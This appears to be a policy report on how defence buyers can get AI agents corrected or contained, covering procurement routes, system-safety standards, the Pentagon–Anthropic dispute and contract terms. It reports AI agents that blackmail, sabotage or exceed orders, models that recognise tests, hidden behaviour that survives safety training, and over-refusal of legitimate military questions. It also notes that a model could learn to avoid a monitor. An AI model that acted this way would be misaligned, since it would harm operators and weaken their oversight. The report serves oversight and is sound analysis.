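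People might pay more attention to each approval request if they got fewer of them. Users are more willing to reject plans than single commands, which gives this some support, although they may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, not because they see a danger. But in Yan's results, people who saw fewer requests didn't block more of the actions that went too far. Bengio and colleagues describe alternatives that let a reviewer do more than approve or reject, such as changing a proposed action or adding information before it goes ahead. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even with its automated check on.

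The obvious remedy for complacency about test scores is to publish what a test doesn't cover. After the incidents, Anthropic named the kind of exercise it had never tried, and OpenAI did something similar when it revised its account of GPT-6 Astra. These disclosures give deployers something specific to test for themselves, but they are much less certain to make anyone more cautious. The caveats about the blackmail score were already public in May, but they didn't reach heise's readers. They might have if Anthropic had put them in the same sentence as the score.

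## What a defence organisation can demand, change or contain

A defence organisation can press a developer to fix a model, retrain the model itself, or limit what the agent can reach. How far it can go with each depends largely on how it obtained the model.

### Three ways to obtain a model

The simplest option for a defence organisation is a hosted commercial model, the same one a bank would use. The model runs on computers controlled by the developer or a cloud company, so the developer can replace it with a retrained version and check the traffic for misbehaviour. The defence organisation can contain the agent but can't change the model's weights.

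Customers can sometimes get a developer to fix a problem by complaining. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon, describes a 2025 example. The commercial version of Claude had refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to make the model usable for that work. Users notice a refusal at once, but they may never notice that an agent has altered a record, so they wouldn't know to complain.

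Another way is to buy a version made for government. Since March 2025, the Pentagon has used models called Claude Gov through other companies' platforms. In its appeal brief in a parallel case, Anthropic (2026) says it trained them to handle classified material, which ordinary Claude models may refuse to work with. Once a Claude Gov model is in place, Anthropic can't see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To correct a fault, it has to train a replacement, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before the Pentagon uses it. The Pentagon and its contractors are responsible for almost all containment. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but the monitor can't block anything and Anthropic can't see the scores.

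A fixed model is easier to contain in one respect, because last month's test results still apply to the model in use today. But its faults remain until a replacement is ready and approved.

The organisation can also download a model with public weights and tune it in-house, which makes the organisation both a developer and a deployer. It can then read every record and experiment with its own training data, much as Google DeepMind did when it traced blackmail in Gemini. But it usually lacks the original training data, and no supplier is responsible for the result.

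| Arrangement | Who can correct the model | Who can contain it | Who can see what it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted commercial model | Developer | Deployer, with the developer's own safeguards | Deployer, and usually the developer |
| Version made for government | Developer, by supplying a replacement | Deployer and its contractors | Deployer and its contractors |
| Open weights tuned in-house | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |

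*EdgeRunner 20B* (2025) shows how well in-house tuning can work. FitzGerald and colleagues at EdgeRunner AI, an American company, fine-tuned a small open model from OpenAI on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. The tuned model matched or beat GPT-5 on most of their military tests and lost very little performance on general tests. The tests cover knowledge and reasoning, so they can't show whether the tuning changed how the model would behave as an agent.

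The company then tried to reduce refusals. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some public models refused as many as 98% of a set of legitimate military questions written by veterans. The researchers edited a military model to remove its tendency to refuse. The share of questions it answered rose by 66.5 percentage points, and its scores on other military tasks fell by about 2% on average. The aim is reasonable, because a soldier who asks about explosives in an emergency needs an answer. But an organisation that removes refusals should also check whether the model has become more willing to do harm that nobody requested.

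Tuning can weaken safety training even when nobody intends it to. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on harmless instructions, and both models became more willing to answer harmful requests. A cyber unit has a more specific worry, because training GPT-4o on insecure code made it misbehave on unrelated questions, and a unit that trains an agent to attack networks would use material that looks rather similar. In Anthropic's experiment with cheating, presenting the cheating as acceptable prevented the wider misbehaviour, so making the authorisation explicit in the training examples might help, but the unit would have to test that. It would also have to repeat the alignment tests after each round of tuning, because the developer's scores apply only to the original model.

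### Remove the hazard first

MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's standard for system safety, already sets an order in which engineers should deal with hazards. The current version is the U.S. Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023). According to a 2024 presentation in the archive of NDIA, a defence industry association, a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard. A new version, MIL-STD-882F, was to follow if the responsible bodies approved it. Under the existing standard, engineers must already assess hazards from AI and autonomous weapons along with all the others, according to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a guide for people who buy military equipment.

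AcqNotes' *System Safety* explains that engineers should always aim to eliminate a hazard if possible. Otherwise, they should reduce the risk as far as cost, schedule and performance allow, choosing from a list of measures ranked from most to least effective. The table applies that list to an agent.

| Measure, from most to least effective | Possible equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|
| Eliminate the hazard through the choice of design | Train the disposition away, or leave out the access that the harmful act requires |
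| Alter the design to reduce the risk | Retrain the model so that it misbehaves less often, or give it less access |
| Add engineered safety features | Block dangerous commands automatically |
| Add warning devices | Have a monitor alert a person |
| Rely on procedures and training | Have staff review what the agent proposes |

Correction belongs at the top of the standard's list because a model without the disposition is the safer design. Some containment belongs there too, because engineers apply the standard to whole systems and the disposition is only part of the hazard. For example, an engineer who never gives an agent the ability to delete firewall logs has removed that hazard by design, even though the model is unchanged.

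Human approval belongs near the bottom of the ranking. The software that holds an action until someone approves it is an engineered feature, but the protection comes from that person's judgement. Army Cyber Command's main assurance about its agents is that all their work has a human in the loop, which is a control of this kind. Testers let through most of the commands that Anthropic planted, which gives some support to the low ranking.

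The standard is harder to apply to the disposition itself. Engineers may rate a hazard as "eliminated" only if it cannot occur, and no test can establish that about a model. The next strictest rating is "improbable", which an example scale in the standard puts at less than one in a million. Even if engineers applied that figure to a single task rather than the agent's whole working life, they would need about three million runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the agent met it (0.999999^3,000,000 ≈ 0.05). The runs would also have to be realistic enough that the model couldn't tell them from real operations.

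Ordinary software causes a similar difficulty, because little can be learned from past data about how likely a new program is to fail. Under the standard, engineers therefore rate software by how much harm it could do and how much control it has. Software that operates dangerous equipment with no chance for anyone to intervene needs the most thorough analysis, including of its code. Rating agents by their degree of control seems sensible, since a deployer knows what access it has given them. But nobody can read a model's weights as an engineer reads code, so the most thorough analysis is impossible for the agents that would need it. This is a reason not to give agents that much control.

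The process also fits AI agents poorly because a guard on a machine doesn't change how the machine works, whereas an agent may respond to its safeguards, and retraining may change how often they catch it. With a hosted or government version, the office running the project also can't redesign the model, so it has to get the "design first" step by contract. The Pentagon rules on which officials may accept leftover risk would still be useful in every case, because somebody would have to put in writing that a harmful disposition may remain.

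### What the Pentagon asked of Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon pressed hardest for the freedom to use models for any lawful purpose. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include a clause allowing this, in a strategy that ranked imperfect alignment as a smaller risk than slow adoption. The clause covers what people may ask a model to do but doesn't address what an agent does unasked. An agent could carry out every lawful order and still sabotage another unit's work.

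Anthropic's terms for military users already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. In talks that began in the autumn of 2025, the company offered to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February, Hegseth gave it three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either exclude it as a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers who might compromise military systems, or compel it to provide Claude under the Defense Production Act. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon six months to phase them out, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

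Courts have split over the designations. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set one aside, ruling that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. In September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

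Anthropic's arguments in the dispute did draw on how its models behave. It told the Pentagon that Claude couldn't yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and warned that a surveillance system using Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. That would be harmful, but it sounds more like a mistake than an agent pursuing its own aim.

Pentagon Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote a memorandum describing Claude as a "black box" that could contain hidden biases or backdoors. He warned that Anthropic might disable the model or alter its behaviour during a war. After Anthropic gave evidence that it has no access to models in use on military networks, the government argued instead that the company might supply a "poisoned" new version.

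The appeals judges were more interested in refusals and unpredictability. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas saying at the hearing that "the model is still unpredictable". Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency among the evidence that made the Pentagon's concern reasonable. Katsas wrote in the majority opinion that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude" to prevent it from doing certain tasks (quoted in Huamani, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

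Anthropic had told the court that it had no remote "kill switch". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Pentagon can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". On this reasoning, the danger lies in the developer's power to change a model's dispositions, which is also the power needed to correct them. A company that can train an agent not to sabotage its operators can also train it to refuse their orders, so a customer who wants misbehaviour corrected has to accept some risk of such refusals.

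The California judge said the Pentagon had never explained why its own testing wouldn't catch a bad model. It could have given a fairly strong explanation, since models sometimes recognise tests and, in the experiment CNAS described, hidden harmful behaviour survived safety training. But that would be a reason to distrust every supplier, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

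As far as published accounts show, neither ruling mentions a request that Anthropic train away the tendencies behind blackmail, sabotage or recklessness. At the February meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said nothing about the model being unsafe. The Pentagon may have raised such faults elsewhere, since Anthropic responds to its feedback on new models before they go into use. In the public dispute, however, almost all of the Pentagon's objections were that a model might do too little rather than too much.

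### What leverage does a buyer have?

Exclusion is a poor way to get a model corrected. A supplier that has lost all its military business has little reason to fix anything for the military. The threat of exclusion also failed in this case, although Anthropic had an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon's continued need for Claude weakened its position. It kept using Claude during the phase-out, and the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

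The threat might even make developers less candid. The appeals court held that the designation depends on what a company does to its product, whatever its motives, so a developer that finds an odd new disposition in its model might hesitate to tell the Pentagon. That risk is probably small for a cooperative supplier, because the majority tied its decision to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, expected that under the ruling whoever replaces Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

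The Pentagon has better leverage each time a developer offers a new model. It can refuse a version that does badly on its tests and keep the old one in service. Refusal delays the developer and loses it some revenue without ending the relationship, and the Pentagon can do the same with the next model. Having other suppliers also helps, and the agreements of May 2026 covered eight companies. But a buyer can apply this pressure only to faults it has thought to test for.

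Military buyers may soon be able to ask AI companies for the findings of external audits. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026. An auditor of internal controls would presumably check whether a company follows its own procedures, for example whether reviewers have good grounds for dismissing warnings about a training environment. The audit wouldn't certify the model's dispositions.

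State laws also put their main duties on developers. Since January 2026, California has required large developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours for reporting. It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois has a similar law that will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). A military unit that tunes an open model would almost certainly fall outside all three laws, even though it is doing part of a developer's work. Developers also can't report incidents on classified networks unless someone tells them about those incidents.

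### What the developer cannot see

Developers learn what to correct by studying records of what their models did. Anthropic could replay the July 2026 incidents hundreds of times because it had the transcripts, but it gets no transcripts from Claude Gov.

A developer may not know what role its model played in a military strike. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from Palantir, helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war that began on 28 February. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision in such cases, and that he did not know what role, if any,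 Claude had played in that strike.

There is no public evidence that Claude misbehaved in this case or contributed to the deaths. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. If a model had contributed, perhaps by presenting old information too confidently, its developer would have had no record to study and might have repeated the fault in the next version.

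Rare faults make this worse. Suppose an agent misbehaves once in 20,000 tasks, and only in military conditions that the developer never tests. If five units each gave it 20,000 tasks a year, each would see about one case a year and might dismiss it as a fluke. Someone with all five records might recognise a pattern, but the developer, the obvious candidate, has none of them.

Secrecy is only part of the obstacle. Anthropic received Top Secret clearances for its facilities and staff after 18 months of vetting, so some of its employees could in principle examine records inside a classified network. The Pentagon could also share summaries of the risk scores that its copy of Claude Gov already records. After a serious failure, cleared staff could recreate the situation with invented names and places and send that version to the developer. They would have to check that this version still produced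 the failure, because fairly small changes to what Mythos 5 had just read greatly affected whether it stopped.

An invented version would also be better for retraining. Models can memorise parts of their training data, so a model trained on secret records would have to stay on networks cleared for those secrets, and users outside those networks wouldn't get the repair.

### When the developer demands containment

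Developers have begun to make their own demands. Since August 2026, Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of containment practices. Testers must check that the environment is sealed where it should be, tell the model what is in scope, and phrase each limit as an instruction rather than a claim about the environment. If somebody leaves an internet connection open by mistake, a statement that there is no connection becomes false and may mislead the model, but an instruction not to use the internet still makes sense.

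Customers who use models with the normal safeguards don't have to follow these practices, but Anthropic is preparing similar ones for partners with access to Mythos 5, which runs without cyber safeguards. A military cyber unit is more like those partners than ordinary customers, because it needs a model that will carry out attacks when ordered to. The California ruling cites news reports that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy an earlier Mythos model in April.

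On a classified network, Anthropic couldn't check whether a customer kept to such practices. It also couldn't enforce its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California calls "a purely contractual limit". The Pentagon likewise can test a finished model but can't see how the developer trained it. Each side could rely more on the other's promises if a third party could verify them.

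A developer can also shift blame to the buyer by asking it to contain the model, which is another case of moral hazard between them. Anthropic concedes that containment doesn't address why a model took a dangerous action. A buyer who accepts containment duties could reasonably make a request about training in return.

### Contract terms for both remedies

In August 2025, the Pentagon published a guide to acquiring intellectual property rights in military AI. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) argues that the dispute with Anthropic exposed a conflicted strategy. Intellectual property rights help determine whether a buyer may retrain a model, keep an old version or let an outsider examine it. But a buyer could own every right it wanted and still learn nothing about the model's dispositions, so the contract also needs terms about behaviour.

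A defence organisation's contract should deal separately with what the model refuses to do and what it does unasked. An "any lawful use" clause covers only refusals. Another clause could require the agent to stay within its authority, report obstacles, and stop when it can't finish a task by permitted means. The buyer should test the two behaviours separately, because a developer could otherwise meet a target for fewer refusals with a model that is also more likely to exceed its orders.

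The developer should disclose which staged tests it used in training, and the buyer should keep some of its own tests secret so that the developer can't train on near-copies of them.

When an agent does something harmful, the buyer should have to preserve the record and give the developer's cleared staff access to it, or to a reconstructed version, by a fixed date. The developer should then have to try to reproduce the failure and report what it found, what it changed and how it tested the change. The developer shouldn't have to promise to find the cause, since even Anthropic couldn't find a single cause for biased reasoning.

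These duties should also cover attempts that the safeguards stop, since those would otherwise cost the developer nothing. Payment could depend on how promptly the developer investigates and how well the model does on the secret tests. It should not depend on the number of alarms, because the developer could lower that number by teaching the model to avoid the monitor, and the buyer's staff could lower it by not reporting alarms.

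Each new version should start under the limits its predecessor had before earning any extra freedom, and the buyer should be able to keep the old version running while it tests the replacement. That would slow the gradual loosening of limits that Lt. Gen. Eubank hopes for, perhaps by months for each model. A unit at war might not accept the delay, so the contract should name the official who can waive it and require a written reason.

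The buyer should promise to give the agent only the access it needs, keep records that the agent can't alter, and have someone able to stop it at any time. An inspector with security clearance could check those promises and the developer's account of how it trained the agent. Inspectors who can check both are probably scarce, and the developer and the buyer would both have to agree to inspection.

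If the buyer wants to do its own tuning, the contract should require the developer's alignment tests to be supplied along with the weights. The developer's assurances about behaviour would no longer apply once the buyer tuned the model, so the buyer would have to rerun the tests before relying on it again.
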